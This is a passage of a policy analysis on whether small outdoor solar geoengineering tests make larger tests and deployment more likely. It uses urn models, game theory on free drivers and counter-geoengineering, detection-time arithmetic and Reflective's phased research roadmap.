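Tang distinguishes these mechanisms, which are processes, from lock-in, which is the state of being entrenched. A slippery slope can end in lock-in but does not have to. For example, a program might gain money and supporters for ten years and still be easy to close.

Cairns points out that writers on geoengineering use "lock-in" for a technical effect, which comes from termination shock, and for the social and cognitive effects that Lin also described. A small test causes no termination shock and involves little investment, so cognitive lock-in is the most plausible of these effects. But some researchers saw signs of cognitive lock-in in the literature more than a decade ago, so anyone measuring how much a new test adds would have to subtract what already existed.

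McKinnon makes the stronger claim that any research program must eventually test its technology by deploying it worldwide, so the existence of a program makes deployment much more likely. This assumes that programs run to the end. A team could instead find out how fast particles grow in a plume, publish the answer and stop. The two sides disagree about whether research programs can stop like this, so McKinnon needs to argue for her assumption.

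Tang concludes that lock-in is "a state to be encouraged instead of avoided", because unchecked feedback could entrench something that nobody wanted and deliberately creating some lock-in in the short term is safer. Tang's thesis on climate engineering, *End of The Line*, also describes early lock-in as a way to prevent "unintended runaway feedback loops".

Part of the disagreement is over what "lock-in" means. For Tang, a technology is locked in when it is entrenched in the systems around it, which could be good or bad. McKinnon says a society is locked in when it keeps something because abandoning it would be too costly, not because of its merits. A critical essay on FindLaw, a legal website, uses the term only for being stuck with something worse than the available alternatives, so by its definition lock-in can't be desirable.

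McKinnon and Tang also disagree about how to govern research. McKinnon thinks early events matter most, so she wants regulators to be able to slow or close a program easily at the first sign of lock-in. She does not ask for a moratorium, but she would not automatically exempt any research from these rules, even computer modeling. An early commitment of the kind Tang favors could itself become the mistake her rules are meant to catch, because people would make it when they knew least.

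Committing to a limit on use, rather than to a particular technology, can meet both concerns. *Solar geoengineering research faces geopolitical deadlock* (McLaren and Corry, 2025) argues that an agreement not to deploy might make responsible research possible. Similarly, Volokh argues that some people who oppose gun registration because they fear confiscation might accept it if a constitutional right ruled confiscation out. But he warns that such a right could also change attitudes and lead courts or voters to weaken the registration law.

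### Two urns

Many of these ideas come from the economics of increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that under increasing returns, small random events can lock an economy in to a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient. Nobody could predict the winning technology from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and standard taxes or subsidies would not easily change the result.

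An urn containing one red ball and one white ball shows how an early event can have lasting effects. Let red stand for an event that favors a larger test and white for one that counts against it. Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same color. If the first ball is red, the urn now has two red balls and one white, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A red draw would raise the share of red to 3/4, and a white draw would lower it to 2/4. The expected share after that draw is

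(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3

The same calculation works at every later draw, so the expected long-run share of red stays at two thirds. If the first ball had been white, the expected share would have been one third. The actual share settles at an unpredictable level, but red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority after a first red draw and only 25% after a first white one. Later draws matter much less. The color of the hundredth ball changes the expected share by only about one percentage point.

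Now suppose each drawn ball goes back with another of the opposite color. After a first red draw, the urn has one red ball and two white, so the next ball is more likely to be white. After ten draws, the expected share of red is within one percentage point of a half, and in the long run the first draw makes no difference.

A successful flight makes the next one easier to engineer, and protest can't undo what the team has learned. But a test that goes ahead may also provoke opposition, which can make permission for the next one harder to get. Outdoor experiments have often struggled to win public acceptance, so a small, visible test probably makes the next one less likely. For a free driver, a country or group able to deploy alone, a test should make the next one more likely, because a free driver may not ask for permission.

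Even a little opposition eventually cancels the effect of the first draw, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the added ball matches the one drawn nine times in ten and is the opposite color one time in ten. The expected share of red is 63% just after a first red draw and still about 57% after a hundred draws. A field with only a few outdoor tests might never run enough of them for the effect to disappear. Draws from these urns also continue forever, but a real program can end after one bad result.

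Arthur's theory applies only indirectly to deployment. It explains why one technology beats another, such as sulfur dioxide over chalk, but does not show that anyone will use either. Two of McKinnon's feedbacks, economies of scale and learning, have the same limit, because she describes them mainly as reasons rival research programs would struggle to get started.

### Signs to look for

A run of successful tests cannot show whether each test made the next more likely. A coin could have a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Its heads and tails would follow exactly the same probabilities as red and white from the first urn. After one head, for instance, the chance of another is 2/3, because the first head is evidence that the coin favors heads, although it has no effect on the second toss. The urn and the coin differ only when someone intervenes.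 Adding a red ball to the urn raises the chance of drawing red next, but placing the coin heads up on a table does not affect the next toss.

If governments were keen on deployment from the start, they could test and then deploy without the test having made deployment more likely. Volokh left historical case studies out of his main argument because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or the second would have happened anyway. Evidence about each mechanism is therefore more useful than a chronological list of tests, especially if signs of that mechanism are missing in comparable places that had no test.

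| Mechanism | Signs that a test is helping the next | Signs that it is having the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|
| Falling cost and sunk-cost bias | The next team reuses equipment and pays less per flight; sponsors cite past spending as a reason to continue | A technical failure raises cost estimates; sponsors abandon equipment they have paid for |
| Normalization and legitimacy | Support for deployment grows more among people who heard about the test than among similar people who did not | Opposition grows faster among those who heard about it; other regulators copy a refusal |
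| Shifts in power | People or firms that gained from the test advise on, or lobby for, a larger one | Opponents stay organized and stop later projects |
| Hype | Funders give the test as their reason for investing, before its results are in | Funders leave after a modest result |
| Step-by-step development | Applicants rely on the last approval, and reviews get shorter as releases get larger | Regulators examine the whole planned series at the start, or demand stronger reasons for each larger release |

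## How one actor's test changes what others do

A test can change the plans of governments and companies that had no part in it. Economists study such effects with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Most of their geoengineering models leave out tests and describe countries that could already deploy. A test would matter in these models only if it changed what a country knows, wants or can do.

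### The country that wants the most cooling

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2012) presents a simple model of the free-driver problem. Weitzman envisioned the free driver as a state that felt endangered.

A simplified version with invented figures shows the logic. Three countries prefer 0.5, 1 and 2 °C of cooling. Each can add cooling at almost no cost, and none can remove any. The planet cools by 2 °C whichever country acts first. If the 0.5 °C country starts, the 1 °C country raises the total to 1 °C, and the 2 °C country then raises it to 2 °C. If the 2 °C country starts, the others do nothing.

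The other two cannot easily undo this, because nobody has a way to collect the sulfate. They could plead with the 2 °C country, pay it or threaten it, but the model doesn't include these options.

Suppose each country's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. At 2 °C, the losses add up to 1.5² + 1² + 0² = 3.25. The lowest possible total is about 1.2, reached when the cooling equals the average of the three preferences, about 1.2 °C. The free driver therefore makes the combined loss nearly three times its minimum.

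Weitzman proposes requiring a supermajority vote for more cooling. In the example, only one country would vote to go beyond 1 °C, so a two-thirds rule would stop the cooling there, and the losses would total 1.25. In his own model, a supermajority rule achieves the best cooperative outcome. The model does not explain why a country that could act alone would respect the vote.

A test changes the amount of cooling here only if it changes the decision of the country that wants the most. If the 2 °C country is already willing to deploy, persuading the 0.5 °C country to join makes no difference. But if the 2 °C country had ruled out geoengineering and changes its mind after reading a test's results, the cooling doubles from 1 to 2 °C. This is true no matter who ran the test, so a cautious country that publishes its findings may help the country whose deployment it would most dislike.

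### When other countries can push back

Counter-geoengineering means deliberately offsetting another country's cooling, for example by releasing gases that warm the planet. Lehmann (2023) adds it to the model in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* and argues that it completely changes the free-driver result. He also counts sanctions as a countermeasure.

The model has two players, a hot country that wants cooling and a cold one that wants warming. Each player can stand for a bloc of similar countries. They choose their interventions at the same time, knowing each other's preferences, and each has this loss:

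Loss = (preferred temperature change − actual change)² + z × (own intervention² + the other's intervention²)

The number z stands for how risky both countries think geoengineering is. In Lehmann's example, z is 1, the hot country wants 2 °C of cooling, and the cold country wants 1 °C of warming. Without an agreement, the hot country cools the planet by 5/3 of a degree and the cold country warms it by 4/3, so the planet ends up only 1/3 of a degree cooler. With an agreement, they could reach the same temperature with a ninth of the total intervention.

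Lehmann's equation also gives the losses in other situations.

| Situation | Loss to the hot country | Loss to the cold country |
|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the hot country can intervene | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Both intervene, against each other | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| They agree on 1/3 °C of cooling and share the work | 2.8 | 1.8 |

If a hot country expects no resistance, it has reason to deploy, since that would cut its loss from 4 to 2. If it expects resistance, it would do better to negotiate, or even to leave the climate alone. The threat of resistance is credible in the model because, once the hot country has cooled the planet by 1 °C, the cold country can cut its loss from 5 to 3 by warming it back up.

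Researchers writing for the LSE tested this kind of deterrence in a two-round game in which players can join a treaty in the first round. Depending on how far apart their preferences are, the players may deploy together, agree not to intervene, or work against each other to control the temperature. The ability to push back stops the free driver from getting its way, which would be a bad outcome, but it can lead to a worse one.

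Researchers disagree about how sharp the conflict would be. Lehmann expects countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia to want less sunlight, which would probably harm Germany, Britain, Canada and Russia. In *Regional Economic Impacts and Emission Responses under Solar Radiation Modification* (2026), Bjordal, van Dijk and colleagues find that most countries would gain economically and only a few would lose, although emissions would rise. If they are right, few governments would have an economic reason to oppose a deployment, and more would have a reason to follow up an encouraging test.

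### Whether an agreement would last

Lehmann models a treaty as a game that two countries repeat forever, and assumes that one violation ends cooperation for good. Each country compares what it gains by cheating now with what it loses in every later period. The agreement holds if both countries care enough about the future.

His equations imply that the most stable agreement requires each country to give the next period at least z/(3z + 2) times the weight it gives the present. That fraction is 0.2 when z is 1 and about 0.31 when z is 10, and it never exceeds a third, so even rather short-sighted governments would keep such an agreement.

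Agreements are less stable when geoengineering seems riskier. Countries that fear the technology would intervene little even if a treaty collapsed, so the threat of collapse does less to deter cheating.

Suppose a series of tests convinced both countries that geoengineering was much safer than they had thought, reducing z from 10 to 1. With the preferences in the example, the agreed cooling would rise from 0.08 to 0.33 °C. The treaty would also be somewhat more stable, but if it collapsed, the two countries' combined intervention would be 3 units instead of 0.3. In this model, reassuring results lead to more geoengineering whether or not countries cooperate.

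Lehmann suggests that the present lack of government programs fits a high value of z. He worries about a middle period in which research has made the technology attractive enough to use, but fear of it still makes agreements fragile, though he calls this very speculative. The model leaves out unequal power and any drawback of deployment apart from risk, and it assumes that each country can see what the other is doing. If a country could cheat unnoticed, Lehmann says, the incentives would be radically different. A plume test that improved methods for detecting sulfate could therefore make a treaty easier to enforce, while the team also learned how to inject it.

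When more than two countries could join an agreement, some may want to exclude others. In the three-country example, the 1 °C and 2 °C countries might agree to cool by the average, 1.5 °C. Admitting the 0.5 °C country would lower the average to about 1.2 °C, so the 2 °C country has a reason to keep it out. Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira (2013) modeled such coalitions using results from climate simulations, and found that members have an incentive to keep a coalition as small as possible while still strong enough to deploy.

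Tests could become a way to earn a place in the coalition. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) describes a precedent in Antarctica. Twelve countries that had shown they could carry out research there signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and seventeen others later won decision-making rights by doing substantial research. If governments expected similar rules for geoengineering, one country's test would give others a reason to run tests, including countries that wanted a seat mainly to vote no.

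### A test as public information

In the models above, beliefs about geoengineering are fixed. But a test matters largely because it changes those beliefs, and a published result can reach every government at once.

Suppose a government will deploy only if it thinks the chance of success is at least 50%, and it now puts that chance at 30%. Another country runs a test that is equally likely to raise this estimate to 60% or lower it to 0%. These figures are invented. The average estimate after the test is still 30%, because a rational government can't expect in advance that a test will make it more optimistic. But the government will deploy at 60%, so the test has raised the chance of deployment from zero to 50%.

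The effect reverses if the government starts at 60%, because it would then deploy without a test. A test that is equally likely to leave it at 90% or 30% reduces the chance of deployment from certainty to one half.

| Belief before the test | Test? | Chance of deployment | Chance of a deployment that succeeds | Chance of a deployment that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | Yes | 50% | 30% | 20% |
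| 60% | No | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | Yes | 50% | 45% | 5% |

The doubtful government would not deploy without the test, so the test leads to every deployment it makes, including the ones that fail. The confident government would deploy anyway, so the test prevents most of its failed deployments but also some that would have succeeded.

No government is deploying geoengineering today. If doubts about success are the reason, every government resembles the doubtful one, and in the short run a test can change their decisions only by encouraging them to deploy. That may change over time. A government that would deploy in 2050 after a string of deadly summers, even without better evidence, resembles the confident one, and a discouraging test result before then could stop it.

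The fixed average also limits how much a test can affect a government's decision. A government that starts at 30% has at most a 60% chance of reaching 50%, since a 60% chance of 50% and a 40% chance of 0% average to 30%. A test that could move it only to 25% or 35% would not change its decision. Many kilogram-scale tests may be of this kind, because they show how particles behave near a balloon but little about the climate.

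Governments may draw different conclusions from the same test result. Suppose three governments start with 30% confidence in geoengineering but require 50%, 40% and 25% before they will deploy it. Without a test, only the third deploys. If a test is equally likely to move all three to 60% or to 0%, either all of them become willing or none does. The average number of willing governments rises from 1 to 1.5, but the chance that any government deploys falls from certainty to one half. Where one willing government is enough for deployment, that chance matters more than the average.

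This simplified model assumes that success is all or nothing, deployment costs nothing, and nobody worries about retaliation. It also assumes that governments read results correctly and agree on what they mean, but experts often disagree about the results of real tests. A test may also influence rivals before it has any results, because they learn from the announcement that somebody is interested. A secret test that leaks could be worse, since rivals would learn of the interest without seeing the data.

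### What people do in the laboratory

Game theory assumes that players reason well, and economists can check this by having people play for money. Abatayo and colleagues tested this for the free-driver problem in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020). Players with different preferences chose how much geoengineering to add to a shared total. Some played in pairs and others in larger groups, and in some versions they could also counteract what others had done.

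The players produced more geoengineering than was best for the group, as Weitzman's theory predicts. When they could counteract each other, losses were heavy, especially in larger groups, and payoffs were very unequal. This is a reason for caution about Lehmann's more hopeful conclusion. His players can commit to an agreement in advance because they foresee the losses from counteracting each other, whereas people in a laboratory may learn about those losses only by incurring them.

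Laboratory games, usually played by students, can show that a model assumes better reasoning than ordinary people manage. If people overshoot in a simple game with clear rules and known payoffs, there is little reason to expect ministers to do better in a confusing one. But governments differ from students, who play for an hour with a few euros at stake. They have advisers and armies, can negotiate for years, and must deal with the same neighbors on trade and borders afterwards. Those ties could make them more careful or give them more to fight about.

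The experiment also gives players the technology from the start, so it cannot measure how a test would change their behavior. Measuring that would require showing a test result to some randomly chosen groups before they play. Lehmann recommends experiments that compare novices, geoengineering experts and potential policymakers, which would also show how closely student behavior resembles that of experts and policymakers.

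### Who could act on what a test reveals

A free driver would need specialized aircraft as well as encouraging data. Horton and colleagues ask who could cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050, a pace they consider unwise. Doing so would take between just under a hundred and several hundred high-altitude aircraft of a kind that doesn't exist today. They count ten states able to develop them: the United States, China, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, Russia, India and Brazil. Aerospace companies depend so heavily on their home governments that a billionaire could hardly order such a fleet without official support.

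Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China could continue deploying against strong opposition. If India tried to deploy while both objected, for example, China could cut off ingredients that India's drug industry needs. Nielsen (2025) likewise names the United States and China as powerful enough to deploy on a large scale alone. Horton and colleagues say nobody can know in advance which country would prevail if the two disagreed.

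*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), a November analysis from Harvard University's Salata Institute, also concludes that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Reynolds and Wagner's *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* explores a possible exception, in which environmental groups or other private actors release material from large numbers of small balloons. This is hard to imagine on a scale that matters, because at 1 kilogram per balloon, the million tonnes a year needed for about 0.1 °C of cooling would take a billion launches, or 2.7 million a day.

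A small test by a start-up may teach many people how to begin geoengineering, but few of them could go on to full deployment. The knowledge would lead to that only if it influenced the United States, China, or another capable state whose deployment both would tolerate.

The fear of a free driver is more plausible for the start of a deployment than for the whole of it, because starting small is easier. Physics World reports an estimate that the first 15 years would cost an average of $2 to 2.5 billion a year, a small fraction of the yearly cost of a full deployment. Horton and colleagues note that all ten capable states could begin a "subscale" deployment, large enough to affect the stratosphere worldwide but small enough for a government to deny that it was causing significant harm abroad. The superpowers might not care enough to stop it. Once it was under way, attitudes could shift in ways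 that made later deployments "either easier or harder."

### Rivals and the record so far

A government might also respond to a foreign test because it fears falling behind. In *Planetary Power*, a November collection from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lazard (2026) warns that states and companies increasingly appear to be seeking a strategic advantage in geoengineering. The collection describes their interests and strategies as "inchoate but evolving quickly." In *Weather sovereignty*, a commentary from the same month, Kelkar (2026) writes that Washington and Beijing are beginning to treat atmospheric modification as a matter of national security.

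This kind of rivalry can start without a test, because fear of what a rival might do can prompt calls for a program before the rival has done anything. The Wire China (2022) quotes a 2021 US intelligence estimate that described an "increasing chance that countries will unilaterally test and deploy" large-scale solar geoengineering. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026) describes a report urging federal research in the United States in case China advanced first. Yet neither the US nor the Chinese government had an official position on the technology when Horton and colleagues wrote in 2025.

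Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, argues that a conspicuous and exclusive form of stratospheric injection could signal a country's power, which would make bigger deployments more likely. Releasing a kilogram of material from a balloon is neither conspicuous nor exclusive, so a government seeking status would gain little by copying such a test and might prefer to start with something much larger.

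Project West Ford, a space experiment that Horton and colleagues describe, shows how a rival once responded to a small test in a shared environment. In 1961 the US military tried to put a belt of hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles, weighing only some tens of kilograms in total, into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers objected, and the government promised no further launches until scientists had evaluated the first. But the needles failed to disperse, so the government planned another attempt. In July 1962 the Soviet Union threatened to destroy any such belt by sending needles around the Earth in the opposite direction. The Americans went ahead in May 1963, and the experiment worked.

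The Soviet Union did not carry out its threat. It complained to the United Nations, and later that year the two countries accepted a compromise requiring states to consult others before potentially harmful space experiments, without giving anyone a veto. The full communications system was never built, because satellites had made it unnecessary. A single Cold War episode cannot show how governments would react to sulfur dioxide, and nuclear testing is a less reassuring comparison. But the episode does show that a rival may try to obstruct a test instead of copying it.

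No state is known to have started a geoengineering program because another country or company ran a small test. This is only weak evidence that it won't happen, because outdoor tests have been few and tiny, and a government with a military motive might not announce its program. To establish such a case, historians would need something like a budget request or cabinet paper that cited the test, and some reason to think the program would not have started anyway.

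Many US legislators have instead proposed banning solar geoengineering. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* counts such proposals in 37 states and at the federal level between 2023 and late November 2026. These are not necessarily reactions to tests either. When Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed one of the bills in 2026, she called it a response to a "non-existent problem."

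## How large a test must be to answer the question

A research program may also grow because small tests cannot answer some of its questions. A small release can show how particles form, clump together and spread. But a test can show how the climate would respond, such as whether rainfall would shift or one region would cool more than another, only if it is large enough to change the climate. If governments mainly want to know about rainfall, they will still have a reason to ask for a bigger test after every successful small one.

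### What a planeload can measure

Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* lists seven processes that would follow a release of sulfur dioxide from an aircraft. The gas mixes in the wake, spreads with the wind and turns into sulfuric acid. The acid forms new particles or condenses on existing ones, and the particles stick together and reflect sunlight. Scientists understand four of these fairly well but are much less sure about the mixing, the spreading and the formation of new particles. All three affect later steps, so errors in predicting them carry through to the predicted final size of the particles.

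*Field experiments on solar geoengineering* (Keith, Duren and MacMartin, 2014) describes high-resolution climate models with grid boxes 30 to 60 km wide. These models can only approximate smaller processes. A release of less than a kilogram can improve some of these approximations. For example, most of the uncertainty about how a new kind of particle would affect the ozone layer comes from small-scale processes, so a test that small could improve a global forecast. Marine clouds are harder, because brightening one patch can change the cloud cover in ways that matter more than the brightening itself.

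Reflective estimates that a successful series of 10-tonne releases would remove about 25% of the uncertainty in how much each tonne cools the planet, and that the 25,000-tonne experiment could remove up to two thirds. These figures are hard to compare because the first refers to variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and the second to the width of the range. Cutting the variance by 25% narrows the range by only about 13%. The 25% estimate also depends on a guess by Reflective's scientists that the small releases would remove half of the uncertainty about the largest particles. If they removed none of it, the variance would fall by 8%.

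In a 2025 letter, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann criticized the small outdoor trials planned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). They said the agency had not shown that such trials could answer the important questions about a sustained global deployment, and they feared that somebody else would use the resulting technology.

O'Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, quote the letter and concede one of its points, that small experiments cannot settle most large-scale uncertainties. But they reply that forecasts of a deployment depend on climate models, which small experiments can improve. They would judge each proposal by its rigor, safety, transparency and usefulness, which includes whether modelers are likely to use the results.

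They set aside engineering tests, such as seeing how high a plane can fly, partly to avoid discussing lock-in, but these tests are hard to separate from ones meant to improve the models. One of their hypothetical tests would release 1,000 kilograms of sulfur dioxide from an aircraft, using three different setups. It would improve the models and show which setup works, and they acknowledge that many people would see it as a trial for deployment. A test like this could make deployment easier even if its scientists cared only about the models.

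### The wait for a measurable cooling

In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three coauthors argued that stratospheric geoengineering could not be tested without full-scale deployment. They reasoned that a small release into clean air cannot show how large the particles would grow during a deployment, when new sulfur dioxide would enter air that already contained sulfate and the particles would grow larger. They also argued that the climate's response to a small release would be indistinguishable from natural variation. Their example of a release with detectable effects was 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year.

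A simple calculation shows how long a test would have to run. Suppose the global average temperature varies at random by 0.1 °C from year to year (one standard deviation), and each year is independent of the last. Take the average over some number of years before the test and over the same number during it. The standard error of the difference is

0.1 × √(2 ÷ years)

A common rule is to accept a change as real if it is at least two standard errors. The number of years needed in each period is then

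Years = 8 × (0.1 ÷ cooling)²

The table assumes 0.1 °C of cooling for each million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year.

| Sulfur dioxide released each year | Cooling | Years of testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tonnes | 0.0025 °C | 12,800 |
| 500,000 tonnes | 0.05 °C | 32 |
| 1 million tonnes | 0.1 °C | 8 |
| 2 million tonnes | 0.2 °C | 2 |

Thermometer records already cover the years before the test, so only the years after it begins require waiting. That wait is inversely proportional to the square of the cooling, so releasing four times as much material shortens it from 32 years to 2. This gives a government that wants an answer sooner a strong reason to run a bigger test.

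MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, offer a way to check the noise figure. They calculate that a ten-year test with a strength of 0.4 watts per square meter could limit one error in predicting warming to 1.5 °C, with 90% confidence. Their method implies

1.28 × noise ÷ (0.4 × √10) × 3.5 × 3.7 = 1.5 °C

The 1.28 sets the confidence level. The last two factors convert a quick response into a slow one and scale it up to a doubling of carbon dioxide. Solving for the noise gives about 0.11 °C, which matches 0.1 °C only approximately because their noise applies to a cooling that switches on and off every few years.

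Even if the noise figure is right, the waits in the table are too short. A cooling of exactly two standard errors would be detected only half the time, and raising the odds to 80% doubles the wait. The planet is also warming by about 0.23 °C a decade, according to Reflective's scientific advisers. At that rate, each 32-year period would be about 0.7 °C warmer on average than the one before it. A 7% error in estimating that warming would be as large as the 0.05 °C of cooling scientists were looking for.

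Real years are also not independent, because a warm ocean tends to keep the following year warm. This autocorrelation means that ten consecutive years contain less information than ten unrelated ones. If, for example, the correlation between one year and the next were 0.5 and halved with each additional year, the 32-year wait would become more than 90 years.

The actual temperature record may make the comparison even harder. MacMynowski and colleagues use a pattern in which slow swings in global temperature are stronger than fast ones, with power inversely proportional to frequency. If this pattern held at every time scale, a longer comparison would not help, because longer averages would smooth out the fast swings but let in slower ones of the same size.

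### Switching the cooling on and off

MacMynowski and colleagues propose a pulsed test to deal with slow climate swings. Scientists would turn the cooling on and off every few years and look for climate changes that followed the same rhythm. This would make the effect of the test much easier to separate from gradual warming. To see how well this might work, the team ran twelve 500-year simulations in a British climate model, making the Sun brighten and dim in cycles of 2 to 64 years.

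A pulsed test of 1 watt per square meter, a little over a quarter of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, would take about 20 years to measure the response of global temperature to within 25%. Measuring the response of rainfall over India would take about 50 years to get within 50% and, by the same formula, more than 200 years to get within 25%. Halving the strength of the test quadruples these times. In most areas a few hundred kilometers across, it would take over 50 years just to detect a change in temperature, and longer to detect one in rainfall.

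Ruling out a bad surprise takes less time than measuring the response accurately. The ten-year test at 0.4 watts per square meter is meant to rule out such a surprise, though a margin of 1.5 °C is wide when the model warms by 2.2 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

A pulsed test could also make a steady deployment look more dangerous than it would be. Land cools faster than ocean, and the temperature contrast between them helps drive the monsoon, so a short pulse disturbs rainfall more than steady cooling would. In the model, Indian rainfall changed up to seven times as much per degree of global cooling in a two-year cycle as under gradual change. No short test can reveal slow effects, such as changes in ocean circulation.

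Robock's opponents partly agree with him. Keith and colleagues estimate that a ten-year test of 0.5 watts per square meter would need about a million tonnes of sulfur a year. That is 2 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, two fifths of the amount in Robock's example. They concede that such a test "may not be meaningfully distinct from a gradual deployment", and MacMynowski and colleagues accept "sub-scale deployment" as an accurate name for it. A test smaller than a full-scale deployment could teach us something about the climate's response, contrary to Robock's claim. But he was right that such a test would be a deployment, which is what matters for the slippery-slope argument.

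A government that insists on measured evidence about its own rainfall must therefore either deploy without that evidence or not deploy. A one-kilogram test does not create this problem, because the detection times are the same whether or not the test goes ahead. But the test can answer an earlier question, leaving the lack of evidence about rainfall as the main scientific reason to wait. Some governments would take that as a reason to stop, and others as a reason to start cooling and find out how their rainfall changes.

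### What volcanoes and ships can replace

Researchers don't need a permit to investigate questions that volcanic eruptions can answer. Eruptions are most useful for questions that would otherwise require the largest tests, because they sometimes inject millions of tonnes of sulfur dioxide at once. The 2024 Ruang eruption released about twelve times as much sulfur dioxide as the proposed season-long experiment, and the result was detectable by satellite. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* program is funding drones to study emissions from volcanoes that erupt regularly.

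But eruptions are poorly controlled experiments. Estimates for Pinatubo range from 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide and from 0.3 to 0.5 °C of cooling, so the cooling per tonne is uncertain by a factor of two. Some models cannot reproduce the particles that satellites and balloons observed afterward, and errors in the models' simulated winds make it hard to tell why. Smaller eruptions often produce no measurable change in climate. Even Sarychev, which released about 2 million tonnes in 2009, produced none.

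An eruption also releases its gas in one huge pulse, often mixed with ash, while aircraft would leave narrow plumes day after day. Eruptions therefore share the rainfall problem of pulsed tests, and drought after one is poor evidence that a steady deployment would cause equally severe drought.

Ship emissions are the closest analogue to marine cloud brightening. An international rule cut the sulfur in ship fuel in 2020, in effect running an unplanned test in reverse. Ocean Visions, a group that tracks ocean-based climate proposals, cites studies that found clouds became less bright and warming over the ocean increased. These findings support the basic idea, but ships emit sulfur pollution instead of carefully sized salt particles, and nobody set aside a matching group of clouds for comparison.

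Some experiments don't require releasing any material. Reflective is considering launching pairs of small tethered balloons, cutting the tethers in the stratosphere and tracking how quickly the balloons drift apart, which would show how a plume might spread. Engineers could also study mixing in an aircraft's wake with software they already use for contrails. These methods could answer parts of the plume question without setting a precedent for releasing sulfur dioxide, but they could not show how new particles form in the plume, which is why Reflective still wants the planeload test.

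### From a planeload to monitored cooling

Reflective published a research roadmap in September 2026. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) describes 45 research activities, arranged like the phases of a drug trial. Reflective's *About the roadmap* estimates that reaching a well-informed decision on whether to begin deliberate cooling would take 10 to 22 years and cost between $370 million and $1.36 billion.

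The planeload releases belong to Phase 1 and the 25,000-tonne experiment to Phase 2. Phase 3 is "monitored cooling", a slow deployment that governments could pause or reverse. Researchers move from Phase 1 to Phase 2 only if forecasts of the effects have become meaningfully more precise, the forecasts point to some form of deployment that would reduce climate risks, and a larger experiment would resolve the important remaining uncertainties. Otherwise they repeat the work or stop.

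Under the condition about remaining uncertainties, the limits of a small test become a reason to run a larger one. The requirement that forecasts show a benefit has the opposite effect, because a disappointing result could end the program. How much protection the gate offers depends on who judges whether its conditions are met. Reflective says independent stakeholders should agree on the final criteria and the process, but no group has yet been set up to do this.

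The requirement for starting Phase 3 looks stricter. Every remaining uncertainty, including those about impacts, must be a low priority by then. That may be impossible for regional rainfall if only a long deployment can measure the effect on it. Governments would then have to stop, relax the requirement or accept a model's forecast instead of a measurement.

The proposed experiments have already become larger. An opinion article from 2025, *We can safely experiment with reflecting sunlight away from Earth. Here's how*, suggested that the second phase might be 10 or 100 times larger than the first, or 100 to 1,000 tonnes. In the 2026 roadmap, it is 2,500 times larger. Reflective says this is because the sulfate must still be detectable against the natural background after spreading across a hemisphere for months. The exact amount is undecided, and the activity's first task is to refine it.

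The same article describes a third phase of perhaps 0.1 °C of cooling over five years. If the cooling grew steadily, it would average 0.05 °C, which is less than the standard error of a five-year comparison (about 0.06 °C), so temperature measurements alone could not confirm that the planet had cooled. Satellites could measure the particles sooner, and comparing the geographical pattern of cooling with forecasts would make the cooling detectable earlier. But scientists who wanted to know about rainfall would still have good reason to ask for the cooling to continue or increase.

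ARIA is also funding a project to find the smallest outdoor experiment that could meaningfully reduce the main uncertainties. Reflective wants simulations to show, before any flight, which measurements of a plume would improve the models. Knowing the minimum useful size would let a regulator refuse any larger test. It could also persuade researchers to skip proposed tests that are too small to be worth doing.

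### Where a line could go

A limit on test size would be easiest to defend if it fell in a range that scientists had no good reason to use. In 2014 there seemed to be a wide range like this between tests of the climate itself and other stratospheric experiments. The largest of the other experiments that Keith and colleagues discussed would have released the equivalent of about 1,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide. The climate test would have used 2,000 times as much every year for a decade.

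Reflective's 25,000-tonne experiment is now in the middle of that range, and the top of the range is 80 times larger. Keith and Smith have discussed a kind of subscale deployment, with effects throughout the stratosphere, that would cover more of the range.

The detection arithmetic still gives some support for a gap. At 100,000 tonnes a year the cooling would be 0.01 °C and would take 800 years to measure, so nobody could justify a release of that size as a test of global temperature. Someone could still justify it by citing Robock's point about how particles grow in air that already contains sulfate. Equipment would not be an obstacle either, because one or two converted wide-body jets could carry the 250 tonnes a day that Phase 2 needs. If they kept to that schedule all year, they would release about 91,000 tonnes.

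The case for drawing a line just above the planeload test is stronger. Smith sees no "blurry line" between such a test and deployment, although he expects the test to strengthen fears of a slippery slope. He has a business jet in mind, which would need about ten times as many flights as a wide-body jet to carry the Phase 2 amount. A larger program would also need dedicated ground equipment and daily flights for a whole season, and outsiders could see both.

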